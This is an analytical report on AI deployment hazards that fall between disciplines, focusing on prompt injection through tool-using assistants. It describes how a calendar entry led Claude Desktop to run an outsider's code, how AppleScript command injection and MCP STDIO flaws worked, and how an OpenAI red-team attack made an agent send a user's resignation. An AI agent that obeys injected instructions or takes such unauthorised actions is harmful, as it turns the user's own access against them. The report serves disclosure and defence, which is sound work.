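# AI deployment hazards that safety disciplines recognise but leave to one another

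## Four disciplines and what each looks for

AI deployment hazards are the ways an AI system can cause harm once people use it for real work. Four fields study them. Machine-learning (ML) safety researchers study and train models to make them behave as intended. AI security specialists protect AI systems from attackers. Human factors is the study of how people perceive, decide and act when working with machines. AI governance consists of the laws, standards, contracts and internal rules that determine who must do what about a system. Some hazards are well known in one or more of these fields but persist anyway. One suspected reason is that the people who describe a hazard expect another field, another company or the user to remove it.

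### One email assistant, four inspections

A company might license an email assistant from an AI developer and connect it to its employees' mailboxes. A large language model (LLM), a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text, reads the incoming mail, summarises it, drafts replies and sends them once the employee clicks "approve". The provider is the party that develops such a system and puts it on the market. The deployer is the party that uses it in its own work, here the employer. A stranger who emails an employee has no relation to either.

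An ML safety researcher would examine the model. She would run it on several thousand emails and requests, count how often it invents a meeting, misstates a figure or writes something it ought to refuse, and try to lower that failure rate by further training. She also worries about distribution shift, a difference between the data on which developers built or tested a model and the data it meets in use. An assistant that did well on English office mail may do badly on a hospital's Portuguese referral letters. She would also test long sessions. A model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and when a week of mail exceeds that limit, the software may replace the earlier parts with a summary (context compaction). An instruction such as "ask me before you send anything" can weaken or disappear as the session grows, a problem called context drift. For most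 of this work she assumes that senders mean no harm and that the employee reads a draft before approving it.

A security specialist would first ask what an attacker could want from this mailbox and which boundary he would have to cross to get it. The obvious route is prompt injection, in which a model obeys text as an instruction when it should only read it as material. The injection is indirect when the text arrives through a web page, email, document or tool. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre by David C, a technical director there, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's model to approve him for interview. The article traces the weakness to the way LLMs work. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which an intruder types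 database commands into a web form, because a database can keep commands and data apart. An LLM has only a stream of text to continue, and David C thinks it quite possible that no complete fix will ever exist. The specialist would therefore measure whether any attack gets through and what the assistant could then do with its access. She would have less to say about what the employee does after reading a false summary.

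A human factors researcher would watch the employee to see how long he looks at a draft before he approves it and whether he catches the bad ones. The researcher would treat the assistant and its error rate as fixed.

The governance specialist would read the contract between provider and deployer, the applicable statutes and the employer's policy to find out who must test the system, who must train the staff and who must report an incident. She may never open the assistant itself. She would check whether each duty has an owner and look for records that the owner performed it. She often has to assume that a party with a duty can carry it out.

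### Trust, reliance and automation bias

"Trusting the AI" is too loose a description of the employee's behaviour, because it covers several different things. Trust is an attitude, whereas over-reliance is the behaviour of accepting a system's output more often than its reliability warrants. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two because a person may distrust a tool and still accept its output to save time. One mechanism that can produce over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence, or to stop looking for such evidence.

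Researchers have several ways of putting a number on reliance. The crudest is agreement, the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the machine's, which also counts people who would have given that answer anyway. "Switch fraction" avoids the problem by recording the person's answer before the advice appears and counting how often he changes it to match. For numerical estimates there is "weight of advice", the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance he could have moved:

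weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an employee thinks a job will take 40 hours, reads the assistant's estimate of 60 and settles on 55, the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. Whether that is too much depends on how good the assistant's estimates are, so none of these numbers shows over-reliance by itself.

They also fit email poorly. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the measures assume one piece of advice and one decision, whereas a person working with an LLM goes back and forth, keeping one sentence and rewriting the next. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) adds that outcome measures cannot distinguish someone who weighed the output before accepting it from someone who accepted it blindly.

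It is unclear how common over-reliance is. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and counted a report as over-reliance only when all three agreed. The yearly number of over-reliance reports rose along with deployment between 2015 and 2025, and their share of all reports did not fall. But the database includes only incidents that people chose to report, and Ibrahim and colleagues concede that much of the evidence of harm consists of isolated cases.

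### Safety, security and intent

The boundary between safety and security has had more explicit attention than the others. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) draws it by intent. It defines a safe system as one that avoids unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data and conditions of use, and a secure system as one that withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. The paper illustrates the difference with a message sent over a wire, which either noise or an attacker could corrupt. To guard against noise, the sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which the recipient recomputes. An attacker can rewrite the message and compute a new checksum to match, so guarding against her requires a code that depends on a secret key.

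A year earlier Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, had compared the two fields in their aims, their threat models, their framing of problems and their treatment in law. Safety work aims to protect the surroundings from the system. Security work aims to protect the system from outsiders. The difference in framing is mathematical. Write L(θ, x) for the loss when a model with parameters θ meets an input x. A safety team typically tries to make the average loss small over the inputs it expects, a distribution D:

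minimise over θ: the mean of L(θ, x), with x drawn from D

A security team plays against an opponent who chooses the input from the set A of everything he is able to send:

minimise over θ: the maximum of L(θ, x), with x in A

A fault that ordinary users would trigger once in a million attempts hardly affects the average, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it every time.

This explains why the two fields can grade the same safeguard so differently. Training a model to refuse harmful requests reduces accidental harm, but a single jailbreak, an input crafted to get round that training, is enough for a security researcher to call the safeguard broken. Qi and colleagues hold that both verdicts are right about different things, which seems fair. They also show that the two aims can conflict, because some methods that harden a model against the worst inputs make it less accurate on ordinary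 ones.

The division extends to funding and law. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded that research under another programme. The US Food and Drug Administration already had a risk framework for medical devices, but in 2014 it had to issue guidance telling manufacturers to consider cybersecurity as well. Congress made this a requirement in 2022. Qi and colleagues suggest that in the United States, a company that shipped a model without safeguards could be liable for the resulting harm. If the company had followed best practice and a user deliberately broke the safeguards, the user's act might cut the causal link to the company. They call this area of law murky.

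The meaning of "safety" is not settled, so a reader who moves between the fields has to check it each time. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use as a safety matter, which Lin and colleagues' own definitions would exclude. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) departs further from both. It describes a gun locked in its owner's safe as secure, and a society as safe when its laws, liability, training and norms keep people from firing guns at each other. On that usage, most of the email assistant's safety would be a matter for governance.

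### An attacker and a trusting user

Now suppose the stranger sends an invoice with an instruction, in white text on a white background, for the assistant to report that a supplier's bank account has changed. The summary repeats this as fact. The employee has found the summaries accurate for months, so he pays.

Lin and colleagues' definitions make the hidden line a security problem. But the employee's mistake looks much like their example of a safety failure, in which a user relies on a model's incorrect medical advice. They recognise that the fields overlap and describe how a security breach can cause a safety failure, and the reverse. However, they analyse the interaction between the attacker and the model. The user enters at the end as the person harmed, and they say little about whether he checks the model's output.

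It helps to split the probability of the loss in two:

P(loss) = P(injection works) × P(employee acts on it, given that it worked)

Security researchers estimate the probability that the injection works. Human factors researchers come closest to estimating the probability that the employee accepts the false output, but their experiments commonly use mistakes that the model made by accident or that the experimenter planted. An attacker can write whichever false sentence the employee is least likely to question. If staff let through 5% of accidental errors, the figure for a competent fraud is probably higher, and it can't be inferred from the 5%. The worst-case reasoning that security researchers use for models also applies to the person reading the output. The safety researcher's tests on honest mail are little help in estimating either probability.

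The remedies have a similar gap. David C assigns the work to those who design, build and operate the system, and recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do. He quotes with approval a rule from an online exchange between two developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing somebody's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then be unable to send money or forward files. This would stop many attacks, but not the invoice fraud, because there the assistant only writes a summary and the employee makes the payment with his own authority.

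Making a person the final check on a system can even leave that person worse off. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), named after a common score for classifier accuracy, describes organisations that leave the use of a risky tool to their staff's judgement. When a medical chatbot recommends a drug the patient should not have, the nurse who failed to catch the error gets the blame. The paper also warns against inferring that a system is safe because its components are. Each part of the email assistant could meet its specification and the money would still be gone. Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for hazards of this sort.

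### Responsibility, culpability and many hands

In this report, a responsibility gap is a known hazard that no party has both the duty and the means to reduce. Philosophers have used the phrase more narrowly.

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that we may hold people responsible only for what they can control, which means they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose how to act. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer transfers control to the operator by supplying an operating manual. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the maker is responsible if the candle explodes. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning after delivery. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that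 he misses a meeting and his firm loses money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings in use, and the operator did not choose it. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be blamed, and that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept the responsibility gap.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, rename this the culpability gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed, and place it beside three others. In the first of these, people lose the ability to explain their actions to one another, and in the second, public agencies lose the ability to explain theirs to citizens. The third, the forward-looking "active responsibility gap", arises when those who design, control or use AI are not sufficiently aware of their obligation to prevent harm,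 or lack the ability or motivation to meet it. Their examples are a manager who sincerely believes that her product's side effects are not her concern, and soldiers who know the law of war but have too little training on a new weapon to comply with it. This is close to the sense of "responsibility gap" used here, except that in our sense a gap can exist even among people who are all aware and well-meaning, if one has the duty to prevent harm and another has the means.

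Scholars disagree about whether the culpability gap is a serious problem. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a range of views from "fatalists" such as Matthias, who think it cannot be closed, to "deflationists", who think existing institutions can absorb it. Much of that debate can be set aside here, because either of the two gaps can occur without the other. Nobody foresaw the lift's behaviour, so there was no known hazard for anyone to neglect. The invoice fraud, by contrast, relied on prompt injection, which has had a name since 2022. A court might well find someone to blame for the fraud, even if the provider cannot cure the weakness, the deployer cannot alter the model, and the employee cannot see white text on a white page.

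The problem of many hands is older than either. Thompson (1980) described it in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. He proposed judging each official by what they caused and what they could have done otherwise, rather than blaming whoever was at the top or everybody together, which were the usual answers. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) considered oil spills and bank failures and found a limit to this approach. Even when every individual has been given a fair share of the blame, the shares do not account for the whole harm. Knowledge of a defect and the power to repair it may have belonged to different people. He proposes appointing independent, well-informed overseers in advance to watch for structural defects and have them corrected. He admits that it is hard for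 overseers to be both independent and well informed, because the people who know are usually insiders.

People usually raise the many-hands problem after a disaster, when they are looking for the culprits. Thompson's overseers would examine a hazard before it did damage and ask who was in a position to act.

### Between fields or between companies

Disciplines can leave a hazard to one another, and so can companies, and the two cases are easy to confuse. If the provider's security engineers say that the deployer should restrict the email assistant's permissions, and the deployer's security engineers say that the provider should train the model to ignore injected text, the gap is between companies, because everyone involved belongs to the same discipline. The gap is between disciplines if a single company's security team assumes that users will check the summaries, while its design team has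 worked hard to make checking unnecessary.

Some direct evidence suggests that the disciplines work separately. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Respondents broadly agreed that research with human participants is valuable, but technical researchers tended to value it less and collaborate across disciplines less than the others did. The team recruited mainly through one multidisciplinary conference, which probably favoured people already inclined to collaborate.

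*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) analysed 3,555 papers from AI safety and AI ethics and classed 95.4% of those it could score as "disengaged" from the other field. This figure should be read with caution. A language model did the scoring, and when the researchers checked a subset by hand, their agreement with the model was moderate at best. Agreement became substantial only after they had read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores. A paper on a narrow technical question also counts as disengaged, even if it had no reason to discuss the other field. AI ethics is also not one of the four disciplines here, though it overlaps with governance and human factors.

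Both works show that researchers in different fields pay little attention to one another, but neither traces a particular hazard that went unaddressed as a result. Most of the public record about particular hazards concerns companies. Vendors' replies to bug reports, court filings and accident reports name firms and individuals, but seldom identify which discipline left the hazard unaddressed. A claim that each discipline left a hazard to another therefore needs separate evidence.

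### Three questions for each hazard

To trace who was left to deal with a known hazard, it helps to ask who named it, to whom they gave the remedy, and whether that party could act. An answer is worth little unless it rests on a text from the field concerned. For example, a security agency's guidance shows what security specialists ask of developers, and a statute shows what the law requires of a deployer. Texts in which a field accepts responsibility for the remedy count for as much as texts in which it passes that responsibility on.

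Texts differ on which discipline over-reliance belongs to. Qi and colleagues list it among the problems of AI safety, giving the example of lawyers who cited fake cases from ChatGPT. Yet they look outside the field for the remedy, saying that users should learn the limits of AI systems and that policies should restrict reliance in critical settings. An employer can write such a policy, but users will find it harder to learn the limits, because a model's false statements are written as fluently and confidently as its true ones.

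Ibrahim and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, ask their own community to take on much of the work. They too want better-informed users, but they expect education to achieve less and less if the systems themselves encourage reliance. So they also propose training methods that stop rewarding unwarranted certainty, and interfaces that slow users down at critical decisions. Some ML researchers are therefore offering to do work that others in their field had left to users and policymakers, although their paper does not oblige any provider to let them do it.

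## A calendar entry that could run code: prompt injection through Claude Desktop's tools

Prompt injection, unlike over-reliance, clearly belongs to one discipline, security. Security specialists named it, and they and the ML researchers who work on it broadly agree about its cause but disagree about who should deal with it. When researchers reported in 2026 that a calendar entry could run an outsider's code on a computer with Anthropic's Claude Desktop, Anthropic replied that users choose their own tools and permissions.

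### Data and instructions in one stream

Claude Desktop is Anthropic's application for personal computers. Like other tool-using assistants, it works in a loop. The application combines the developer's standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the user's request into a prompt, and the model continues the text. If the model writes a tool call, such as a request to list this week's appointments, the application runs the tool, adds the result to the text and lets the model continue. The model only writes text, and the surrounding software carries out any resulting action on the computer.

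Call the standing instructions s, the user's request u and the material that a tool returned d. The model picks each next token, a word or piece of a word, from the distribution

P(next token | s, u, d)

and everything to the right of the bar can influence the choice. Developers insert markers to show where the request ends and the calendar data begins, and they train the model to disregard instructions in the data. But the markers are tokens too, and disregarding instructions is a learned habit that the right wording may overcome. Databases avoid the problem with parameterised queries. The programmer sends the command with blanks in it, the database works out what the command will do, and only then does it fill the blanks with whatever a visitor typed. The visitor's text arrives too late to change the command. A language model has no such earlier stage.

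David C, the NCSC technical director, suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but he argues that nobody can fully fix it in a language model. Designers should therefore assume that a successful injection can do whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools.

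The severity of an injection therefore depends on what else the user has connected. Strangers can write to a user's calendar by sending an invitation, but a calendar tool looks low-risk because reading a calendar can't damage a computer. A tool that runs commands on the computer can do almost anything, though strangers can't normally reach it. If an assistant has both tools, it could read a stranger's instructions in an invitation and run commands to carry them out.

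Users approve tools one at a time, but each tool that reads outsiders' text opens a route for an attack to every connected tool that can do damage. Someone who connects six tools of the first kind and four of the second has made ten decisions and opened 24 routes, not counting those that pass through more than two tools.

### The calendar attack and Anthropic's reply

LayerX, a browser security company, described the attack in *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published on 9 February 2026. Desktop extensions are add-ons installed with one click from Anthropic's marketplace. Each contains a server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI models to tools and data. Claude's extensions run without a sandbox, the closed-off environment that keeps browser extensions from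 directly accessing the rest of the machine. They can therefore read files, use stored passwords and execute commands.

Researchers at LayerX created a Google Calendar entry with instructions in its description to download some code and run it. They then asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it". Claude read the entry and passed the instructions to a second extension that could execute commands, which ran the code. This is remote code execution, the ability to run a program of your choice on someone else's machine. LayerX used no hidden text or special phrasing, so anyone who opened the calendar could have read the instructions.

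LayerX holds that calendar data should never reach a command-running tool unless the user has given informed consent at least once. That seems right as a default, though the model's mistake was less absurd than it sounds. A programmer might well write a calendar reminder to update and rebuild a project, and be pleased if Claude did it. The same words would be an attack if a stranger wrote them, and the model had no dependable way to act on that difference.

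The flaw's severity score of 10.0 is the maximum on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* reports that Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, said he assigned the score himself, although LayerX writes that the flaw "earned" it. Under version 3.0 of the system, one of the two he used, a flaw can score 10.0 only if the attack requires no action by the victim. If asking Claude to look at the calendar counts as an action, the score is 9.6. Both scores measure how bad the attack is on a vulnerable machine, not how many machines are vulnerable. LayerX puts the number of active users at more than 10,000 and the number of affected extensions at 50, but does not estimate how many users had installed both a calendar tool and a command runner. The OECD's *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability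 in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users* (2026) repeats the user figure in an AI-generated summary, so it adds no independent support.

Anthropic told LayerX that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model". It described the MCP feature as a local development tool whose users explicitly configure the servers they run and grant them permissions. A spokesperson added that a victim would need to have installed the tools on purpose and "granted permission to run them without prompts". In the fuller statement in Security Boulevard's *Flaw in Anthropic Claude Extensions Can Lead to RCE in Google Calendar*, the company wrote that "the security boundary is defined by the user's configuration choices" and by the existing controls on the user's system.

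LayerX calls the attack "zero-click" and says it ran without consent, whereas Anthropic says the user had consented. Both can be true, because the victim clicks nothing during the attack but had earlier allowed the tools to run without confirmation. LayerX's write-up does not mention that earlier permission. This is a serious omission, because a user who still required confirmation for the command runner could have refused to let the command run.

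Still, a user could let the tools run commands without asking and not realise that this also let strangers supply the commands, particularly after a one-click installation from the developer's own marketplace. The term "local development tool" also poorly describes a product that people use to manage their appointments.

Anthropic was in a better position than the user to prevent this attack. The calendar extension can't track how the events it returns are used, and the command runner can't trace where its instructions came from, but Claude Desktop handles both calls. It could require confirmation whenever a powerful tool runs after the model has read outside text, regardless of what the user had allowed earlier. This would annoy some users and wouldn't protect those who approve everything, but users can only approximate the rule themselves by switching confirmation back on for each dangerous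 tool.

### The flaws that Anthropic fixed

Anthropic had received reports about the same product line seven months earlier and handled them differently. On 3 July 2025, Koi Security told the company about flaws in three extensions that Anthropic had written for Chrome, iMessage and Apple Notes, which together had more than 350,000 downloads. Anthropic confirmed the severity as 8.9, began partial fixes that month and released full ones on 28 August. Koi verified the fixes on 19 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Claude Desktop Extensions Vulnerable to Web-Based Prompt Injection* gives the same severity and confirms that the flaws were fixed.

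The fault was an old one called command injection. When Claude used the Chrome extension to open a web address, the extension pasted the address into a line of AppleScript, a language for automating Apple computers, without neutralising quotation marks. An attacker could write an address that ended the quotation early and continued with a command. The attacker would put this address on a web page for Claude to read while answering somebody's question, so Koi's attack also began with prompt injection. The repair ensured that a request to open an address could do nothing else, but it didn't make Claude any better at ignoring instructions on web pages.

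The two cases differ in several ways. Anthropic wrote the three extensions, while LayerX's attack depended on how Claude combined two tools. Programmers have known how to fix command injection for decades, but prompt injection has no complete fix. The most important difference is probably that the Chrome extension did something outside its advertised purpose. People who install a tool for opening web pages haven't agreed to let it run arbitrary commands. In LayerX's demonstration, each tool worked as described, and the harm came from combining them. Bug reports normally identify a component that departs from its specification, but no component did so here.

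Whether a flaw is classed as a vulnerability can also depend on whether the user has to approve the action. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes an attack on AI coding assistants in which text from a web page causes the assistant to change its own MCP settings so that it starts a program the attacker has chosen. The assistant Windsurf made the change without asking, and the flaw received an entry in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Others, including Cursor and Claude Code, asked the user to approve the edit, and their makers did not count the problem as a vulnerability. OX objects that the user may approve the edit without knowing its contents or purpose. An approval prompt does lower the risk, but how much depends on what the user understands when clicking, and the remaining risk passes to the user.

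### What the protocol leaves to implementers

An MCP deployment has a host, clients and servers. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop. A client inside the host manages each connection to a server, which offers tools or data. MCP governs the messages between clients and servers.

The November version of Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) opens with principles that would have covered the calendar attack. Hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", and users must understand and consent to every operation. But the document follows a convention, common in internet standards, that gives words like MUST their defined force only in capitals. These musts are in lower case, so they lack that force. The document also says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and that implementers SHOULD build consent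 flows and access controls. Under the convention, SHOULD means a strong recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason.

The concession is fair, because a message format provides no way to check whether an application showed its user a confirmation box. The protections against the calendar attack therefore depend on the host's developer and on the user understanding "all data access and operations", which is a lot to expect of someone who wants help with appointments.

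Syed (2026), who has his own security scanner to promote, says in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* that MCP has no normative security requirements. This is an overstatement, since the protocol has binding rules on authorization. His account of trust between host and server is more useful. The host relies on the server to keep its tools within their proper scope, and the server relies on the host to send vetted requests. He writes that both assumptions often fail in practice, because the requests come from a model that outside text can influence. He recommends that servers treat every request as untrusted. That would have prevented Koi's attack, because the extension would have checked the web address. It wouldn't have prevented LayerX's, because a command runner has to execute commands even if it treats them as untrusted.

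### The dispute over command execution

In April 2026 OX Security, which sells software for finding flaws in code, extended the argument from one application to the underlying protocol. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* concerns STDIO, the method an application uses to start an MCP server on the same machine. The application passes a command to Anthropic's software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made code, and the SDK runs it. The command is supposed to launch a server, but the SDK doesn't check that it will. If no server appears, the SDK reports an error, but only after the command has run.

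This is harmless when the application's developer writes the command, but dangerous when a settings page lets others enter one. bdtechtalks, in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, gives the example of LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows. The researchers found 915 copies of it open to the internet, where anybody could submit a command without logging in. This kind of attack does not require a model to misread anything. Prompt injection is only one of OX's four routes, so most of its findings are about conventional command injection in software used for AI.

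OX reports that it ran commands on six live services, made more than 30 disclosures and obtained at least ten CVE entries. It also submitted a harmless test server to 11 public directories, nine of which listed it. These demonstrations are stronger evidence than the headline numbers. The 150 million downloads include repeated downloads by the same developers, and many of the resulting programs will never accept a command from a stranger. The estimate of 200,000 vulnerable servers is an upper one, and OX found only about 7,000 publicly accessible. In the same announcement, OX tells customers that its products now detect the problem.

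OX wanted Anthropic to change the SDKs, and Anthropic declined. Reports of its reasons mix the words of several parties. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the only word Anthropic explicitly put on the record was "expected", and it was OX that characterised Anthropic's position as holding developers responsible for checking inputs. Longer sentences from Anthropic have been published, but they come from its correspondence with OX. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes one, and flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post whose author promotes a competing tool, takes another from OX's report.

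| Wording | Whose words | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| "expected" | Anthropic's | VentureBeat |
| not "a valid security vulnerability" | Anthropic's, in a statement to OX | ITPro |
| "a secure default" | Anthropic's, as OX quotes them | flyingpenguin |
| "the responsibility of the application author" | LangChain's, another maker of AI software | flyingpenguin |
| checking inputs "is the developer's responsibility" | OX's summary of Anthropic's view | OX Security |

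The reason given in the ITPro statement is that the user can "approve or deny" a change to a file. This applies to the coding assistants, where an injected instruction edits a settings file, but it hardly applies to a web service where a stranger types the command and no user sees it. The statement may have been a response to a narrower report than the one ITPro printed it with. Anthropic later revised its security policy, which now advises caution with STDIO.

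The best defence of the design is that launching a program means running a command. ARMO, another security company, argued that STDIO is no more dangerous than installing a package with npm, a widely used tool for downloading other people's code, and that teams should vet MCP servers as they vet packages. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* reports this view and calls it technically substantive but practically irrelevant, because so many projects had made the same mistake. The npm comparison works for a developer who installs a server on his own machine, but it doesn't cover the LangFlow case, where the command could be chosen by someone other than the person it would harm. When dozens of independent teams misuse a function in the same way, it is reasonable to ask for a safer default, even if each team was at fault.

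CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) adds that few developers tried to filter commands, and that those who did failed. Flowise and Upsonic, two tools for building AI agents, accepted only a short list of approved programs. OX got past the list by giving one of those programs an argument that made it run something else. Critics of Anthropic take this as proof that developers can't filter commands reliably on their own. The bypass also weakens the case for one of OX's own proposed fixes, a list of allowed commands inside the SDK, because a central list that permitted the same programs could be bypassed in the same way.

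OX's other suggestions look stronger. An application could refer only to servers defined in advance in a fixed file, or the SDK could refuse free-form commands unless the developer set a flag with an alarming name. Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, who leads OX's research team, told bdtechtalks that such a flag would preserve what the protocol can do. Careless developers could still set the flag, but reviewers could find it by searching the code.

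In the replies that OX collected, several companies placed responsibility for security elsewhere. LangChain pointed to the application's author. FastMCP, which makes another widely used library, said it was following the MCP specification, which leaves security to implementers. Cursor relied on the user's click. Some makers answered that their products run commands inside a sandbox. OX accepts that this protects other users' data, though an attacker could still use the computing power. All these parties build software, so the gap is mostly between companies and hardly at all between disciplines.

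Anthropic had donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, as Tom's Hardware reports, a month before OX first contacted the company. Changing the standard would then have needed the agreement of other maintainers, although Anthropic could still propose a change and alter its own products.

### What the July 2026 revision moved

A large revision of the protocol took effect on 28 July 2026. Earlier versions could keep a session, a server-side record of who was connected and what they had been doing. The maintainers removed sessions, mainly so that big services can spread requests over many machines. A server that needs to remember a shopping basket now issues an identifier, which the model passes back with each later request. The protocol "no longer manages that state for you" (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though developers may do so themselves.

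This moves a security task to developers. If a developer uses identifiers that an outsider can guess, the outsider may be able to take over another customer's work or read their data. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026) reports this warning from Akamai, a company that sells network security. Maxim Zavodchik, its senior director of threat research, says that critical boundaries are "now entirely dependent on how developers implement them". The maintainers see an advantage in the model being able to see and reason about these identifiers, but an attacker can also inject an instruction asking the model to misuse anything it can see. A server would have to check that each identifier belongs to the party presenting it.

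"Entirely" is an exaggeration, because the revision also took some burdens off developers. It removed sessions, so attackers can no longer hijack them. Servers may ask the user for input only while handling a request from the user's side, so they can't send unsolicited prompts. Clients must verify which authorization server issued a response, which blocks one way of confusing them. The maintainers also deprecated Roots, a feature through which an application told a server which folders to work in. By IntuitionLabs's account, Roots was advisory and never confined a server to anything, so deprecating it removed no safeguard. IntuitionLabs also notes that authorization in MCP remains optional.

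The changes in the announcement don't affect how an application launches a local server, and they don't stop the application from passing calendar text to a command runner. The number of people exposed to these decisions keeps growing. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports 400 million SDK downloads a month, four times the figure at the start of the year, and more than 950 servers in Claude's directory.

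The same post describes a feature that complicates Anthropic's reply to LayerX. A company's administrator can authorise a connector once for the whole organisation, and employees then have it from their first login without any setup. An employee who types "take care of it" may therefore have made none of the configuration choices that are supposed to define the security boundary. Central control does let employers enforce a policy, and an administrator probably knows more about the risks than most staff. The feature works through the company's login system, so employees would probably still decide for themselves whether to have a command runner on their own computers.

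### Training, approval and policy

ML researchers try to fix the problem in the model. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this approach for Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. OpenAI trained a second language model as an attacker, using reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding success. The attacker drafts an injection, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, reads the agent's private reasoning and revises the draft. It repeats this several times. In one successful attack, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, and a planted email caused the agent to send his resignation to his chief executive instead. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that worked, and has already shipped a version trained this way to all Atlas users.

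The method has the worst-case form that security work requires, but only over the attacks that the search has found. If F is that set and A is everything an attacker could send, then

maximum loss over F ≤ maximum loss over A

and training reduces the left side directly. How much it reduces the right side depends on how closely undiscovered attacks resemble the known ones. OpenAI expects that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The post gives no success rates from before or after the training, so readers can't tell how much safer the agent became.

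Published attack success rates deserve suspicion. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Even a truly low rate may be too high for a tool that runs commands. If an injection works once in a hundred attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 300 invitations has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

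Besides training, OpenAI uses monitoring and other safeguards outside the model, and its agent asks for confirmation before it sends an email or buys something. OpenAI also advises users to examine each confirmation, stay logged out of accounts they don't need, and avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", which is very nearly the request LayerX made. The advice is sound, but following it means not using an agent in the way that makes it attractive.

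The other remedies fall back on user approval, which is where human factors has the most to contribute. A confirmation box helps only if the user can tell a bad action from a good one. In the calendar case, a box saying that Claude was about to run a build command would have left out the important fact that the command came from someone else's invitation. Naming the source would give the user something to judge. Someone who has approved 200 harmless actions also has little reason to read the next one carefully, and the people who use the tool most will be the most tempted to turn the prompts off. In their statements about consent, the vendors do not say how often users catch an injected action, which one would need to know to rely on user approval.

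David C advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a residual risk that no product will remove. He says security teams and the managers who own the risk should know this before they deploy a system. They should also log what the model reads and does, and investigate failed tool calls, because an attacker usually needs several tries. If the organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool. Otherwise, he expects a wait for safer defaults. SQL injection became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and safer defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches. LayerX advises against using MCP connectors on any system where security matters. An employer can adopt such a rule, but a home user has no security team to set one. Paz has also called for a shared-responsibility model between AI companies and their customers, and EU law imposes cybersecurity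 duties on some providers.

### Enforcing permissions outside the model

David C recommends deterministic safeguards outside the model, which ordinary program code enforces even when someone has completely fooled the model. The simplest are a sandbox and narrow permissions. If the command runner works in a sealed-off copy of one folder, a hijacked model can damage that copy and little else. This restriction also prevents the model from doing useful work elsewhere.

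CaMeL is a more ambitious design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, which they presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It restores the order of events that protects a database, in which the system settles the command before it looks at the data. It uses two language models and an interpreter, a conventional program that executes code line by line:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request but none of the outside material. It writes a short program that lists the tool calls needed.
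2. The interpreter runs the program. When a step requires reading an email or a calendar entry, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which can extract a date or an address but can't call any tools.
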